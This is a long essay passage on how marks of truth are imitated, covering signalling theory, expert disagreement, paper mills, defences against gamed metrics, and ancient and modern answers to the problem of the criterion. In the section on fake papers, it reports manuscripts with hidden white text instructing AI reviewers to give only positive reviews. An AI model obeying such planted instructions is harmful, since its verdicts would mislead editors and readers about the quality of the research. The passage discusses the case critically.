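|---|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| After imitation | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| After false claims also multiply | 180 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 27% |

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after seeing the mark = odds before × (share of true claims with the mark ÷ share of false claims with the mark).

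The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the mark favours truth. Imitation cuts it from 9 to 1.5. If 20% of claims are true, the odds before seeing the mark are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 3 to 8, or a 27% chance that a claim with the mark is true.

Even then, the mark raises the reader's confidence in a claim from 20% to 27%. It provides no evidence once false claims carry it as often as true ones. If imitators try harder to get the mark than honest people do, false claims can carry it more often than true ones, and it becomes a reason for doubt.

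True claims carry the mark as often as before, so a defender of the mark can still correctly say that 90% of them have it. The reader, like the migraine patient with her journal, can't tell from the mark alone that anything has changed. If she keeps trusting marked claims at the old rate, she will be 90% confident in claims that are true 27% of the time. Ancient critics of the Stoics raised the extreme case, a false impression that nobody could tell from a true one.

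### When a mark is too expensive to fake

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a degree could raise someone's wages even if she learned nothing useful from it. If studying takes less effort for able people, a degree can be worthwhile only for them, so employers can use it to identify them.

The same reasoning applies to claims. Suppose that people gain a certain amount when readers accept their claim because of a mark. Someone with a true claim will acquire the mark if it costs her less than this gain. Someone with a false claim will do without it if it would cost him more. The mark therefore separates true claims from false ones completely when

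cost if the claim is true < gain < cost if the claim is false.

If the two people gain different amounts, each person's cost has to be compared with that person's own gain. A high price alone doesn't separate true claims from false ones. A journal that charges every author $3,000 keeps out people who can't afford it, whether their claims are true or false.

Suppose a journal asks authors for their raw data. A team that ran its trial spends $500 tidying the files, while a team that didn't would have to spend $5,000 inventing convincing ones. If a publication is worth $2,000 to either team, only the honest team submits. If a university then starts paying $10,000 for each paper, both teams submit, even though the data rule and the cost of faking haven't changed. Goodhart's law arises in this model because the reward for publishing has risen above the cost of faking, so supplying raw data is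 no longer a reliable mark of a real trial.

Some people can acquire a mark more easily than others, so few marks perfectly separate true claims from false ones. The share of false claims that carry a mark is the share whose makers gain more from it than they give up to get it. Imitation can stop spreading while the mark is still partly informative, but only if readers notice the imitation and trust the mark less. Imitators then gain less from the mark, until the next one would give up more than they gained.

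The cost of faking can include the risk of being caught. If faking a mark costs $1,000, success brings $10,000 and exposure costs $50,000, then faking stops paying once the chance of exposure is above 18%, which is ($10,000 − $1,000) ÷ $50,000. This is why a signature on a tax return can be informative even though anyone can sign.

| Mark | Cost if the claim is true | Cost if the claim is false |
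|---|---|---|
| Technical vocabulary and footnotes | Low | Low |
| A doctorate or a prize | High, but paid before anyone made the claim | The same |
| Shared raw data | Low for a team that did the study | Higher, because the data must be invented and consistent |
| A bet or a money-back guarantee | Low | High for a liar, but a sincerely mistaken person expects it to be low |
| A precise prediction, published in advance, that comes true | Low | High, unless the predictor can make many and hide the misses |

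A doctorate is a weaker mark of truth than the effort of earning it suggests. A biochemist spends years on hers, but afterwards she can attach it to a false claim about magnesium as easily as to a true one. A mark is evidence for a particular claim only if it is harder to acquire when that claim is false. Bets deter people who know they are wrong, so they test sincerity, but many false claims come from sincere people. Of the marks in the table, successful predictions and shared data come closest to meeting the condition, and both require someone to look at the predictions or the data.

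### Choosing between experts

Most people can't examine the data, so they rely on experts, and experts disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts to believe. She can't judge the medicine or the physics, so he looked for evidence about the experts themselves. He listed five kinds, and someone who wants to pass for a reliable expert can copy all of them:

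1. **How well each expert argues**, and especially how well she answers the other's objections. A speaker can get this from practice in debating.
2. **Whether other experts agree.** An organiser can collect signatures from people with titles, or from people who would have signed anything.
3. **What people who know the field think of each expert**, including the bodies that award degrees. A campaign can found its own institute and give its own prizes.
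4. **Each expert's interests and biases.** A sponsor can pay through intermediaries, and can accuse the other side of chasing grants.
5. **Each expert's past record.** An expert can publicise her successes and keep quiet about her failures.

Agreement is the most useful of these marks when people reach it independently. Suppose a doctor endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, a claim she endorses is 80% likely to be true, and a second endorsement from an equally good doctor who judged independently raises that to 94%. If the second doctor simply repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%, as it would with a hundred such doctors.

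A layperson needs to know how independent the experts are of one another, and Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that she will struggle to find out. Scientists rely on one another constantly. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. Some of this reliance is healthy and some is groupthink, and the right amount differs from field to field. Climate sceptics can accept that most climate scientists disagree with them but reply that the scientists copied one another, and an outsider would need to know a lot about climate science to judge that reply.

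Levy finds the same difficulty with the other kinds of evidence. To tell whether an expert won an argument or merely sounded better, the listener has to understand the subject. Track records help when non-experts can interpret them, but even a car mechanic's record is hard to interpret. If the new brake pads work, the customer knows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. In harder cases, experts disagree about what happened. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, while other research found that overall mortality tends to fall during a recession.

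Levy compares a layperson who settles such disputes to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement in a field that isn't hers. We distrust a physicist who pronounces on vaccines because she lacks the training, and a layperson has even less. He concludes that Goldman's criteria let people extend trust they already have but can't give them a basis for it. Someone who trusts universities can go on to trust their graduates, but a person who trusts a network of alternative healers can extend that trust in the same way, and checking credentials more carefully won't correct her.

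This is the problem of the criterion in a practical setting, since a person needs some reliable judgements about experts before she can use the marks of expertise. But Levy's pessimism applies mainly to disputes that last. He grants that the criteria filter out some bad advice, and he argues that where a record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute has ended. The remaining disputes are therefore the ones in which the criteria did worst, so they are a poor guide to how well the criteria work overall. Philosophers rarely write about the routine successes, such as a patient ignoring advice from a stranger with no medical training.

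### Real experts in false stories

In *Identifying fake experts*, van Eck, Hameleers and van der Goot found that misinformation uses real experts more often than impostors. They started from a database of 2,129 statements that fact-checkers in Belgium and the Netherlands had examined between 2021 and 2023. Of these, 61 were misinformation about climate change or COVID-19. They analysed the 33 that fact-checkers had rated false and that appealed to experts or scientific evidence.

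In most cases the experts were legitimate, but the writers had quoted them selectively, out of context or in support of something they hadn't said. One article used remarks by Belgium's coronavirus commissioner about the difficulties of compulsory vaccination as proof that he wanted it. Another cited a real research paper to support the claim that respirators had killed almost all COVID-19 patients. A reader who checked only that the commissioner existed and held the post would not have discovered that the article misrepresented him.

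The study was small and qualitative and covered only false statements, so it can't show how much more often true claims cite experts, which a likelihood ratio requires. It does show that imitating an expert can take no effort, because a writer can use the name of someone who spent a career building a reputation. It also suggests a check that most readers can make. It is hard to tell whether the commissioner is a good judge of vaccine policy, but anyone can find the interview and see what he said.

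That check doesn't help when a qualified person makes the false claim. *Misplaced trust in expertise* uses the term "rogue expert" for someone who is competent in a field but repeatedly makes claims in it without adequate reasons. One of its examples is Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2008 and later made wild claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Because a rogue expert's degrees, publications and prizes are genuine, the paper calls rogue experts more dangerous than impostors. A scientist who rejects the consensus but describes the evidence fairly is a dissenter rather than a rogue expert. However, a layperson usually can't tell whether someone has described the evidence fairly.

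People can also manufacture agreement online. *Trusting scientific experts in an online world* (Boyd 2022) describes research on networks of climate-denial blogs that link to one another. The blogs repeat and cite the same non-experts, who start to look like authorities. The blogs also fill the search results that a doubtful reader would use to check their claims, so she may mistake ten blogs repeating one source for ten independent sources.

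### Whether to change the reader or her surroundings

In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), Levy argues that people who reject climate science or vaccines mostly aren't reasoning worse than anyone else. Nearly everyone forms beliefs by deferring to people whom their community treats as authorities, and humanity owes most of its knowledge to this habit. The habit misleads people when somebody has polluted their environment with false signs of authority. Lessons in critical thinking would do little to fix this. Levy would rather change the signs, so that reliable sources reach more people and real experts are easier to recognise. He compares this with the rules and trade associations that developed when buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

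Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree that the environment matters most, but deny that uncritical deference is rational. They imagine a cult leader who predicts the end of the world. When the date passes, he uses complicated astronomy to explain why the end will come a year later. His follower can't check the astronomy, and he still has all the marks of authority he had before. But she can see that a man who changes his story after each failure is probably not a reliable expert.

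The example works because a dated prediction is hard to get right by accident, so it comes close to meeting the cost condition. It also weakens Levy's suggestion that people have usually used the easy tests already. Real religious movements have survived several failed dates, so some disputes last because people have an easy test and don't apply it.

Simpson and Handfield also object that someone has to clean up the epistemic environment. To decide which sources should reach more people, that person must compare experts' records, methods and incentives, which Levy says laypeople can't do. Simpson and Handfield argue that leaving this to a few specialists while everyone else defers doesn't solve the problem, because if it is rational to defer to recognised authorities simply because they are recognised, it is rational for the specialists too. This objection is more damaging to Levy's book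 than to his 2024 paper, whose main point about what novices can judge doesn't require deference to be rational. But any programme for making the signs of expertise more reliable needs a way to identify experts, and Levy worries about the power this would give to governments and companies.

Stephen Gadsby, in a reply also called *Bad Beliefs*, thinks that individuals can do more than Levy allows. He argues that it is often easy to see whether a community rewards accuracy, even if it is hard to tell an expert from a clever fraud. The message board 4chan, where several conspiracy theories started, carried the warning that "only a fool would take anything posted here as fact". Few unreliable communities are so open about it, and the blog networks that Boyd describes imitate the norms of science as well as its vocabulary, so Gadsby's test would work best on communities that aren't trying to look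 reliable.

### Imitation that nobody planned

The imitators described so far acted deliberately. In *Why Do Irrational Beliefs Mimic Science?* (2017), the philosophers Stefaan Blancke, Maarten Boudry and Massimo Pigliucci explain how pseudoscience can come to look like science without anyone designing it to. People are somewhat careful about what they accept, and many of them respect science without knowing much about how it works. More people will therefore accept a strange belief if it happens to have scientific trappings, and they then pass it on with those trappings.

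A small advantage in spreading is enough to make most retellings of a false claim sound scientific. Suppose 10% of the people who repeat a false health claim mention "studies" or "quantum effects", and these versions spread one and a half times as well as the plain ones in each round of retelling. After ten rounds, about 87% of the retellings include the scientific language, even if everyone believes the claim and repeats it just as they heard it. Harmless hoverflies came to look like wasps in a similar way, because birds ate more of the ones that didn't.

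Planned and unplanned imitation often occur together. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that a state couldn't require its schools to teach "creation science", the editors of a creationist textbook replaced "creationists" with "design proponents" in their draft. The account by Blancke and his co-authors explains why such language would catch on, whoever introduced it. It doesn't show how much pseudoscience arose each way, and case histories are unlikely to settle that.

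Fines and disgrace deter people who weigh the risk of faking a mark of truth against the gain, but not someone who sincerely repeats a false claim, who isn't making that calculation. To guard against unplanned imitation, a mark must be hard for a false claim to acquire by accident. A false claim can easily pick up the vocabulary of true ones, but it is much less likely to build up a record of successful predictions, provided that people remember the failures as well.

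### Fake papers and hidden instructions

Deliberate faking happens on an industrial scale in academic publishing. Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or worthless research papers and sell authorship of them. A doctor who needs publications for a promotion may gain far more from a paper than a mill charges for one. Where employers count papers, then, faking a publication doesn't cost enough to make publication a reliable sign of real research.

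In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025), published in PNAS, Reese Richardson and colleagues looked for signs that such fraud is organised. They searched for editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* whose accepted papers were later retracted more often than chance would explain. A group of 45 editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers and about 30% of those it retracted. Many of the 45 had also written retracted papers. The team also linked papers that contained the same duplicated images, and found large clusters that tended to appear in the same journals at about the same time, as one would expect if somebody had produced and placed them in batches.

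By one estimate, based on collections of papers that investigators suspect came from paper mills, the number of suspected papers doubled about every 1.5 years, compared with about 3.3 years for retractions and 15 years for the scientific literature as a whole. At those rates, the suspected share of the literature doubles roughly every 20 months. The rates can't continue for long, and part of the increase may be due to investigators getting better at finding fakes. A suspected paper also isn't a proven fraud, and a fraudulent paper can state something true by luck. But if fakes really are growing faster than retractions, the chance that a given fake will be retracted is falling, which makes buying one less risky.

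This combines both changes in the table at the start of the section. Fake papers get published more often than false claims used to, and there are more of them. Corrupt editors also let a mill choose the reviewer, whereas someone who can only imitate good papers has to convince the reviewer.

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported an easier method. It found 17 manuscripts, posted online before peer review, that contained hidden text telling AI systems, for example, to give only a positive review. The authors had made the text white or tiny so that a program would read it but a person wouldn't notice it. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

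One co-author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by handing their work to an AI. Such a trap is reasonable, but a better one would tell the AI to include an odd phrase that the editor could search for. An instruction to praise the paper helps the author whether or not anyone is caught. The 17 papers don't show that the trick worked, and later sections deal with AI judges that are fooled. Under the cost condition, approval from a reviewer who follows the hidden instruction is no evidence of good research, because a sentence in white text takes no effort to add and has no connection with the paper's quality.

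### Four defences and their costs

David Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) reviews ways to make a measure harder to game. The paper is about performance measures in general, but four of its suggestions apply directly to criteria of truth: using several measures, choosing among them at random, choosing the measure after people have acted, and keeping it secret.

**Diversification** means relying on several marks. Suppose that 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones carry each of three marks, and that the marks are independent within each group. If half of all claims are true, a claim with all three marks is 77% likely to be true, compared with 60% if only one mark is checked and found. But if a paper mill sells all three as a package, so that the same false claims carry them all, three marks give about as much evidence as one. Manheim similarly points out that testing pupils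 in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on tests. Extra measures also confuse the people who have to meet them, and the evaluator has to work out how each could be gamed. Honest researchers have more work too, since they must now acquire three marks.

**Randomisation** leaves people unsure which measure will count. Suppose a journal has ten possible checks, such as asking for the raw data or telephoning the clinic, and time for two. If it announces the two in advance, a paper mill prepares for those two. If it draws them at random after submission, a mill that has prepared for five of the ten gets through only 22% of the time. But honest papers have flaws too. A sound paper that would fail one of the ten checks gets through 80% of the time, so one in five such papers is rejected by chance while similar ones are published. Manheim warns that randomisation makes a system seem less fair,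 and in this case the complaint would be justified.

**Criteria chosen afterwards** can't be targets, because nobody knows them in time to act on them. An evaluator can look at the results, see that someone has inflated one measure, and ignore it. But she may also choose a measure that favours her friends or supports what she had already decided, and people learn too late what counted. Manheim suggests announcing all the measures beforehand and allowing the evaluator only to drop some or change their weights, ideally with an uninvolved third party making the choice.

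Having the evaluator choose the criterion late is compatible with preregistration. Preregistration stops a researcher from picking a criterion that suits her results, and the evaluator's late choice stops her from tailoring her results to the criterion. Both rules keep the choice of criterion away from the person who would benefit from it. Neither works when the claimant and the evaluator are the same person, or when they are friends, as some of the editors and authors in the PNAS study may have been.

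An evaluator can keep the criterion secret. In school exams, pupils know the subject but not the questions, so the best preparation is to learn the subject. Manheim thinks secrecy suits cases like this, where people understand the goal without knowing the measure, and works best when the evaluator uses a measure once and then replaces it. But people work out what an evaluator rewards by watching who gets rewarded, and staff who know the criterion can sell it.

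All four defences make imitation harder. Reducing what people gain by it can also help. Manheim recommends using some measures only to set a minimum standard, or attaching smaller rewards to them. If a university asks for three good papers and ignores the rest, its staff have no reason to buy a fourth, though someone with two still has a strong reason to buy a third.

A secret test of truth is also harder for outsiders to check. Suppose a journal tells the migraine patient that it detects fake papers by a method it can't reveal. She can't ask a statistician whether the method makes sense, or find out whether the journal applies it to its own editors' papers. She has to take the journal's word for it, when the journal's reliability is what she wanted to check. The journal could publish each method after retiring it, as exam boards publish old exams, along with how many fakes the method caught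 and missed. Outsiders could then assess that method, though the journal would already be using another.

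## Philosophical answers to the circle between claims and criteria

Every defence against imitation depends on someone who can already tell some true claims from false ones. A journal that chooses its checks at random, for example, still needs to know that those checks pick out sound papers. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about how anyone could come to tell true claims from false ones in the first place.

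### The Stoic criterion

Much of what we know about the ancient dispute comes from Cicero's *Academica*, a dialogue written in 45 BC. In it, the Roman general Lucullus defends the Stoic criterion with arguments he learned from the philosopher Antiochus. Cicero answers for the Academics, the sceptics who had taken over Plato's school.

An impression, in this dispute, is the way something strikes a person, as when it looks to her as if there is a dog in the garden. According to Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, an impression gives knowledge if

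- it comes from a real object,
- the object has shaped it, so that it shows the object as it is, and
- it has a form that it could not have had if it had come from anything else.

Most of the dispute is about the last condition. Lucullus asks how anyone could be absolutely confident of an impression that might have looked the same if it were false. Cicero says he would hardly bother to argue with a follower of Aristotle who spoke of knowledge through true impressions without this condition.

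The Academics' argument has four premises:

1. Some impressions are true and others are false.
2. Nobody can know anything through a false impression.
3. If two impressions don't differ, it can't be that one gives knowledge and the other doesn't.
4. For every true impression, there could be a false one exactly like it.

It follows that no impression gives knowledge. The Stoics objected most strongly to premise 4. The Academics supported it with examples of twins, eggs, and signet ring imprints that look alike, and of dreams and delusions that convince people while they last.

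In Cicero's dialogue, Lucullus replies that no two things are exactly alike and that a trained observer can find the difference. The Servilius twins' family could tell them apart even though strangers couldn't. Poultry keepers on the island of Delos could reportedly look at an egg and say which hen had laid it. Painters see things in shadows that other people miss, and musicians can name a piece from its first note. A wise person who can't yet distinguish two things withholds judgement until practice has taught him how. Lucullus also argues that dreams lack the clarity of waking life and that we dismiss them when we wake up. This reply is weak because a dreamer needs to notice the lack of clarity while she is still asleep.

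Antiochus also thought that the Academics contradicted themselves. He argued that they could say some impressions are false only if they had noticed a difference between true and false ones, yet they denied that there was a difference. Cicero answered that the Academics believed in truth and merely lacked a mark that certifies it. He was right that the two premises, that some impressions are false and that no mark distinguishes them from true ones, are compatible. A shopkeeper, for example, can learn from the bank that he took some forged notes on Saturday without knowing which customers gave them to him.

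The experts of Delos are a better argument, but they had to learn their skill. Presumably they watched particular hens lay particular eggs and then studied the eggs, so they knew which hen had laid an egg before they could tell by looking at it. Practice can improve a criterion for someone who already knows some of the truth.

Suppose a farmer judges 99% of eggs correctly. Out of 10,000 eggs from ordinary hens, he will mistake about 100 for eggs from his prize hen. A dealer who has learned what the farmer looks for can put those 100 in one basket, and the farmer will be wrong about all of them. Nobody in Cicero's dialogue considers a dishonest dealer, but selection pressure makes premise 4 a much more practical problem than dreams do. The dealer needs only enough copies to fill the basket, not a perfect copy of every true impression.

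### Carneades and the voyage to Puteoli

Arcesilaus, the first sceptic to lead the Academy, agreed with Zeno that a wise person never holds a mere opinion. He concluded that if nobody can know anything, every belief is a mere opinion, so a wise person won't believe anything. The Stoics objected that such a person couldn't act.

Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BC, answered that people can act on plausible impressions. Cicero's example is a man about to sail to Puteoli, four miles away, with a good helmsman, a reliable crew and calm weather. He doesn't know that he will arrive, but he goes aboard because it is plausible that he will. Lucullus finds this absurd, since a false impression can be just as plausible as a true one. Cicero replies that the Stoics also rely on plausibility when they sail, sow crops, marry and have children.

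Sextus Empiricus reports that Carneades distinguished three grades of impression. The lowest is merely plausible. The next is also consistent with the person's other impressions. The highest is one the person has also examined in detail. In Sextus's example, a man walks into a dark room, sees a coil of rope and takes it for a snake. He jumps over it, turns back, and notices that it isn't moving. But snakes are sluggish in winter, so he prods it with a stick. How thoroughly someone should check an impression depends on what is at stake and how much time there is. We might question one witness about a trifle and several about something important.

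Zeno and Carneades wanted different things from a criterion, and the difference matters for the modern answers too. Escaping the circle between claims and criteria could mean justifying a criterion without assuming what it is supposed to establish, or it could mean being able to correct errors, including errors in the criterion. Zeno wanted the first, through an impression that justified itself. Carneades' approach allows the second, since the man with the stick can find out that he was wrong about the snake, but it offers no self-justifying impression.

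The two kinds of escape also respond differently to selection pressure, although the ancient authors don't discuss this. If somebody learns to counterfeit Zeno's special impression, a Stoic who trusts it completely has no reason to check further. A follower of Carneades can always try another test, so a swindler who has prepared for the stick must also prepare for whatever the follower might try next.

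### Starting from a rule or from particular cases

Chisholm's example of methodism is the empiricist rule that knowledge must derive from sense experience, which he finds in Locke and Hume. He objects that the rule is "very broad and far-reaching and at the same time completely arbitrary", since the empiricist decides about every claim at once and gives no reason for choosing this rule over another. He also objects that it rules out too much. If a person can know only her present sensations, she can't know that there are trees or houses, that she had sensations yesterday, or even that there is a self who has them.

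The objection that a criterion condemns too much works only against criteria that do, and Chisholm allowed that somebody might find a better version of methodism. The charge of arbitrariness seems to apply to particularists as well, because they don't support their starting claims either. However, a particularist who is wrong about "this is a hand" loses one claim, while an error in the methodist's rule casts doubt on everything she accepted because of it.

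Chisholm and other particularists trust the senses until they have reason not to. Their best argument comes from the English philosopher G. E. Moore. If a theory implies that nobody can know that this is a hand, we have more reason to reject the theory than to doubt that it is one.

To a sceptic, particularism begs the question, because it assumes what is in dispute. Krister Talvinen (2009), in *The Inevitability of Skepticism*, complains that one could settle the problem of free will in the same way, by announcing that we do choose our actions. He also quotes Robert Amico, who wrote the only book-length study of the modern problem. Amico points out that if begging the question counts as dealing with the problem, then methodists can deal with it too. Chisholm replied that he had never claimed to solve the problem, which he thought had no solution. He favoured particularism because it let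 philosophers get on with giving an account of knowledge. This is a good reason to work as a particularist, but it doesn't show that the starting claims are true.

Particularists have an advantage under selection pressure that Chisholm didn't mention. A fixed rule gives everyone a fixed target. When researchers learned to get significant results where there was no real effect, a strict methodist whose criterion was significance would have had to accept those results and couldn't have described what had gone wrong. Simmons and his colleagues could use their Beatles experiment to show that the criterion was failing because their readers already knew that a song can't make anyone younger. In the same year, 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments, eight of them with significant results, in which people seemed to sense future events. Many psychologists went on believing that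 nobody can do this and concluded that their field's standards were too loose.

Such confidence can also be misplaced. Many learned people in the eighteenth century were certain that stones don't fall from the sky, so they dismissed reports of meteorites.

Even when the known cases are true, a criterion derived from them may not cover new cases. Suppose the migraine patient has learned from painkillers that a remedy works if she feels better soon after taking it. This rule is reasonable for painkillers but fails for tablets that are supposed to prevent attacks, because people tend to start them during a bad month, and a better month usually follows anyway. People who sell useless tablets do best with conditions that often improve without treatment, so they will tend to offer her products for the very cases where her rule fails.

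### What sceptics have to assume

In the form Chisholm discusses, scepticism rests on two assumptions, though it can look like the only answer that assumes nothing. The first is that the answer to each question, which claims are true and how we can tell, depends on the answer to the other. The second is that, if so, neither question has an answer. Particularists and methodists deny the first assumption, and coherentists deny the second. Chisholm concluded that scepticism had no more to recommend it than its rivals did.

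A sceptic could reply that she makes no assumptions and merely notices that everyone else's answers fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this, arguing that the faults of two theories give no more reason to choose the third than to choose either of the first two. That argument is too quick against a sceptic who only suspends judgement, as Sextus did, because she doesn't need another theory to justify not choosing. It works better against someone who asserts that knowledge is impossible.

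Talvinen defends a position between the two. He grants that we may know most of what we think we know. But he argues that we can't tell whether we do, so we aren't entitled to say that we know it.

Sceptics who accept no claims avoid accepting false ones, but they are still exposed to selection pressure, because people can also profit when others reject a true claim. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", and his industry spent decades demanding more proof that smoking causes cancer. A company that wants a claim rejected can always ask for a justification of the evidence, and then for a justification of that. The philosophical sceptic can protest that she doubts the company's claims equally, but anyone deciding whether to smoke must either smoke or not. A smoker who withholds judgement will probably carry on smoking, which is what the company wants.

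### Starting points that we can revise

Paul Moser tried to improve on Chisholm's particularism by letting people revise the judgements they start from. A person begins with considered judgements about particular claims, derives criteria from them, and revises both until together they give the best explanation available. Moser argued that this method doesn't rule out in advance that we know very little about the world, because any starting judgement may later be rejected.

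One answer is to begin the inquiry with a provisional list of true claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that a sceptic could agree that we can begin this way but doubt that we will end up with much knowledge. The answer doesn't satisfy a sceptic who denies that we can begin, since even a provisional list requires us to pick out some claims as true.

Ernest Sosa distinguishes two levels of knowledge. A person has *animal knowledge* if sufficiently reliable faculties gave her a true belief, even if she has never thought about their reliability. She has *reflective knowledge* when she also understands how her faculties produce true beliefs. On Sosa's view, she may use her animal knowledge to build this understanding, much as a child uses her eyes to learn about eyes from a diagram, so she doesn't need an approved criterion before she starts.

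This explains how we could come to know that we are reliable. Whether it answers the sceptic depends on what she asked. Talvinen objects to theories of this kind that a sceptic can grant that we have knowledge *if* our faculties are reliable, but she wanted to know whether they are. On his view, a person who can't tell true beliefs from false ones doesn't know anything. Other philosophers find it obvious that children and dogs know things they can't defend, and Talvinen admits that the dispute may come down to conflicting intuitions.

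Animal knowledge depends on the surroundings as well as on the knower. Suppose a reader kept trusting the invented journal from the first section as it declined. Her habit would be the same, but it would become much less reliable. Her reflective view of the habit, built from what she had read earlier, would still be favourable. Moser and Sosa, neither of whom was writing about selection pressure, both allow her to revise that view, but something would first have to show her that it needed revising.

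### Making claims and criteria fit together

Coherentists revise claims and criteria together, without giving priority to either. Suppose somebody believes that lying is always wrong, but also that it would be right to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. A methodist would keep the principle, while a particularist would keep the judgement about the case. A coherentist would look for the change that makes her beliefs as a whole fit together best, and keep adjusting them until she reaches reflective equilibrium. In *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*, Michael DePaul (1988) sees the equal treatment of principles and judgements as the main attraction of this method, which the political philosopher John Rawls had made famous. Several of Rawls's critics complained that his starting points were too weak to support a moral theory. DePaul answers that these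 critics still assumed that one kind of belief had to come first and support the rest.

Each of the two versions seems to beg the question against someone. Andrew Cling agreed with the sceptic that neither question has an independent answer but denied that this makes them unanswerable. Particularists and methodists can ask how he knows that there is no independent answer. Cling later abandoned the view for a sceptical one. DePaul takes no position on whether there is an independent answer, but his coherentist still begins with beliefs about which claims are true, and a sceptic will not grant her those. DePaul concedes in a note that he doesn't claim to avoid begging the question.

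Nicholas Rescher added a practical test. A person picks a criterion, uses it, and sees whether it serves her purposes. She then has to show that this success is connected to truth, which she can do only if her theory of the world, her criterion and her results fit together. Amico regards this as methodism with coherence as the criterion. Rescher might not have objected, since he thought people could "meet and overcome" the problem but not solve it.

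Agreement between fallible criteria can reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose that three reviewers judge the same large collection of claims, that each has a fixed accuracy that is the same for true and false claims, and that their mistakes are independent. The first and second reviewers agree on 74% of the claims, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. A statistician can work out each reviewer's accuracy from these rates without knowing whether any of the claims are true.

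Let *u* be twice a reviewer's accuracy minus 1, so that a perfect reviewer has *u* = 1 and one who tosses a coin has *u* = 0. For any two reviewers,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = *u* of one × *u* of the other.

The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The first two involve the first reviewer, so multiplying them and dividing by the third gives the square of her *u*, which is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. Her *u* is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The other two reviewers are right 80% and 70% of the time.

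But −0.8 also squares to 0.64, so the reviewers would agree at the same rates if they were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To rule this out, the statistician has to assume that at least one of them does better than a coin toss. This assumption is far weaker than "the journal is reliable", and many people would readily accept it. But it is still an assumption about which criteria track truth, so a sceptic can reject it.

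Selection pressure undermines the assumption of independence in particular. If all three reviewers copy their verdicts from the same leaflet, they always agree, and the formula gives each of them an accuracy of 100%.

A determined person can also make a false body of belief coherent. Suppose a man invents a story with ten details. There are 45 pairs of details, and if each pair has an independent 5% chance of clashing, the story has about a 10% chance of containing no clash. Looking for contradictions would therefore catch about nine in ten careless liars. But a liar who checks his own story and starts again whenever he finds a clash needs only about ten drafts on average to produce one that passes the test. Training a language model to give consistent answers could likewise produce answers that are consistent but false.

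A coherentist can reply that her beliefs have to fit her observations as well as one another, and that the liar doesn't control her observations. This is a good reply if she makes the observations herself, but it is less useful when she learns about them from somebody else's report, as with most of medicine.

### Starting from how things seem

Earl Conee proposed an approach called applied evidentialism, which begins with evidence instead of beliefs. The evidence is how things seem to us, both about particular matters ("that seems to be a hand") and about criteria ("it seems sensible to trust eyesight in good light"). We then reflect on these intuitions, giving some up and ranking some above others, until they settle into equilibrium. Kevin McCain, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and William Rowley defend this answer as the one that doesn't beg the question, since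 it can seem to a person that there is a hand in front of her without her assuming that there is. Conee allows that the process might end with no criterion looking right, in which case we would have to suspend judgement about everything.

McCain and Rowley respond to the obvious suspicion that Conee is a methodist whose criterion is reflective equilibrium. They argue that someone can use a method without having any beliefs about it, just as a driver who never goes above 50 mph obeys a 50 mph limit even if she has never heard of it. This shows that someone who uses reflective equilibrium needn't start with the belief that it is a good method. But a critic can still ask why its results deserve our trust, since the limit a driver unknowingly obeys may be sensible or foolish.

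If we defend reflective equilibrium by saying that we endorse it on reflection, we are using the method to support itself. Philosophers call this rule-circularity. It differs from ordinary circular reasoning because the conclusion isn't among the premises. The standard example is the argument that inductive reasoning, which projects past patterns into the future, has usually worked and so will probably go on working. The argument doesn't include "induction is reliable" as a premise, but only someone who reasons inductively would draw the conclusion.

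Philosophers disagree about whether this circularity is vicious. Cling and Jonathan Vogel think it is, while Richard Braithwaite, James Van Cleve, Sosa and Conee think at least some of it is harmless. The objection is that bad rules can pass the same test. For example, a gambler may believe that a long run of failures makes success more likely. His way of thinking has failed him for years, so by his own rule it is due to succeed. Similarly, if a leaflet includes the sentence "everything in this leaflet is true", anyone whose rule is to trust the leaflet can conclude that her rule is a good one.

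Defenders can reply that a reliable rule gives its user knowledge even if she hasn't first shown that it is reliable, and that the gambler's rule isn't reliable. That could be true, but the gambler would say the same about our rule. A rule-circular argument therefore can't show an undecided person which rule to adopt.

This kind of self-support still has some value, because a rule can fail its own test. For example, no experiment has confirmed the rule that we should accept only what an experiment has confirmed. Induction could have failed too, if patterns in nature had usually broken down as soon as people relied on them. The next section discusses arguments from a source's track record, which involve the same kind of self-support.

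Starting from how things seem also doesn't protect anyone from selection pressure, a problem that McCain and Rowley's defence doesn't address. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students several times, weeks apart, how likely various statements were to be true. The students gave higher ratings to statements they had met before, whether true or false. An advertiser can therefore make a claim seem truer to the patient by repeating it before she begins to reflect. If he has influenced enough of her intuitions, she may still accept the claim when she reaches equilibrium.

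### Giving up the question

Amico thought we should dissolve the problem instead of solving it. He held that a question is a problem for someone only while she has rational doubt about the answer. She can lose the doubt by learning the answer, or by recognising that nobody could give one. People stopped trying to square the circle once they understood that it was impossible. Amico argued that we likewise cannot answer the two questions in a way we could justify to a sceptic, and that whoever sees this no longer has a problem.

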